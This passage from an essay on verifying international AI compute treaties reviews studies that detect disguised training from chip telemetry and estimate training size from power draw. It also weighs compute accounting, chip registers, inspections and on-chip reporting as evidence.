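Ansari found that nobody had systematically measured how well classifiers recognise training when a customer disguises it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) has since done this on a small scale. It took nine readings once a second from Nvidia chips, rather than metering a building. The chips already provide these readings, which include power, temperature, memory use, clock speed and data traffic. None of them exposes a developer's code, data or weights.

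Rahman and Tajdari's sample contained 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, in machines with up to eight chips. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 attempts to evade detection. Another 352 ran finished AI models, and 185 did other work such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them.

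| What the classifier had to judge | Result |
|---|---|
| All workloads, including known kinds of disguise | 98.2% correct |
| Kinds of disguise left out of its training | 95.2% correct on average |
| Disguised training on several chips at once | At least 99.6% detected |
| Unfamiliar disguises designed with inside knowledge of an earlier classifier | 43% to 87% detected |

The results have a physical explanation. To run a model, a chip makes one pass through it. To train the model, the chip must also work backwards through it to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. Training therefore needs about three times as much computation as running the model on the same amount of text, and developers can rearrange that work but can't avoid it.

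The classifier was 98.2% accurate, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training. When training is rare, these false alarms can outnumber the correct ones. If inspectors checked 10,000 half-minute samples and only 100 came from training, they would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 300, so three-quarters of the alarms would be false. Inspectors would need to look for repeated alarms from the same machines over hours or days, then ask the operator for an explanation.

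The experiment also leaves out much of what a treaty would need. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a cluster of thousands of chips, or chips from companies other than Nvidia. They assumed that the operator could not falsify the readings. Preventing falsification would require tamper-resistant hardware that is not yet in use. They compared the chips' reported power with a meter at the wall only for 49 workloads on one desktop computer. Their result is good evidence that trustworthy readings from inside a machine can identify training, but it does not show that an electricity meter outside a data centre can do the same.

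### Estimating how large a run was

A treaty that limits FLOP also needs a way to measure the size of a training run, because detecting training doesn't distinguish a small permitted run from a huge forbidden one. Another experiment tried to estimate the FLOP in a training run from the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the data passing between them. It used two Nvidia V100s, a chip several generations old, and 88 variations of a simple training program. The experimenter ran each variation ten times, calibrated the estimate on two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest, repeating the calibration and test with 200 random divisions.

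The basic method estimates the number of operations by taking the energy used above the idle level, subtracting the energy spent on moving data and on fixed overheads, and dividing the rest by the energy needed for each operation. Its median error was 15.1% with all three signals. The error fell to 12.9% with power alone, because the other signals added more noise than information. A small neural network that used all three signals reduced it to 10.4%.

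An error of 10% would be acceptable, since a run just over 10^25 FLOP differs little from one just under it. When the experimenter tried to distort the estimate, the median error rose to about 25% under the most effective approach, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. At that error, a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would be estimated at 10^25. Inspectors could allow for this by investigating anything above 60% of the limit. A more serious failure was that the monitoring program could not reliably recognise when a disguised run had started and finished, and an estimate that covers only part of a run is of little use.

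The same person designed both the monitor and the attacks, so an independent opponent might find more serious weaknesses. The programs trained on random text and used only 16-bit arithmetic. The experiment did not test newer chips, clusters of more than two chips, real frontier training or meters outside the computer.

A power reading does not show how much computation took place, partly because utilisation varies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range for utilisation of below 1% to around 90%. It proposes using meters for compute accounting instead, which means checking whether the work a data centre declares is enough to explain how long its chips were busy.

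At the Virginia site, 100,000 chips running for 30 days give 72 million chip-hours. Meters on the servers could confirm that the chips were busy throughout. Suppose the developer declares one run of 10^26 FLOP:

**Chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (full speed per hour × utilisation)**

At 40% utilisation, the run accounts for 69.4 million chip-hours. The remaining 2.6 million would be enough for another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the strictest limit in the table above. If the inspectors cautiously assumed that the developer could have reached 50%, the run would account for only 55.6 million chip-hours. An honest developer would then have to explain the other 16.4 million, which would be enough for a hidden run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At a site this large, a modest disagreement about utilisation can involve more computation than the entire limit in some of the proposals.

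Inspectors can reduce that uncertainty if the operator gives them some access. They could rerun parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could also watch the operator run its usual permitted work, with temporary access to the code, and record the power and network patterns. If later readings matched, inspectors would not need to see the code again, but a large change would justify another check. Scher and Thiergart rate this method as highly feasible within two years, though they are unsure how stable the patterns would be.

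### What registers, inspections and chip reports add

A chip register records how many chips exist, who owns them and where they should be. Seven of the eight proposals include one. The supply chain and the concentration of ownership make a register manageable. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the share of compute held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025. But a register can become out of date as soon as someone moves a chip.

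Inspectors can use power readings as a cheap way to check the register between visits. The readings can indicate missing chips as well as extra ones, the case described earlier for Abu Dhabi. A site with 10,000 registered H100s should draw about 8 to 10 MW on average if it uses the usual 60% to 80% of its power capacity. A reading of 4 MW for several months would suggest that many of the chips were idle or had been moved elsewhere, and would give inspectors a reason to visit.

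Inspectors can count chips, examine cables and question staff, none of which a power meter can do, and inspections could begin without waiting for new technology. However, governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to data centres that handle military or intelligence work, and a visit shows only what is there that day unless the inspectors leave cameras or other equipment behind. A power meter runs continuously and reveals much less about the work done there, so a government might accept meters at sites where it would not accept permanent inspectors.

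Reports from the chips could give the most detail, including which program ran and for how long. Only four of the eight proposals include checks built into the chip. Baker and colleagues consider such checks the most revealing of their six kinds of evidence, but warn of unsolved security problems, since each government would have to trust hardware that its rival might have designed. External power meters are easier to add to existing chips and easier for both sides to examine.

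| Evidence | Best at showing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Whether a known site is running, and roughly how hard | They do not identify the work |
| Chip register | How many chips a country should have | It misses chips that nobody recorded |
| Inspection | Whether a site matches its declaration | It is intrusive, and someone must know the site exists |
| Chip reports | What each chip has been doing | The secure hardware is not ready |

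Baker and colleagues similarly break down the cost of metering by what is measured. A few standard meters can measure a whole building, but inspectors must then estimate how much of the power went to cooling and other equipment. Meters on each server are more accurate but require thousands of devices. Metering individual chips would require redesigned servers. The agreement could start with meters for whole buildings and add finer ones at the sites inspectors have the most questions about.

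Power use is strongest as evidence when the agreement requires chips to be off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system where operators shut down any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors check continuously that it stays off. Nobody then has to interpret patterns of power use or argue about efficiency, because a large cluster can't train a model without electricity. The meters would have to cover batteries and on-site generators as well as the grid supply, and measure the computer halls separately from the lights and pumps. At the Virginia site, an unexplained 1% of normal demand would be 1.3 MW, enough to run 1,000 H100s and complete 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.
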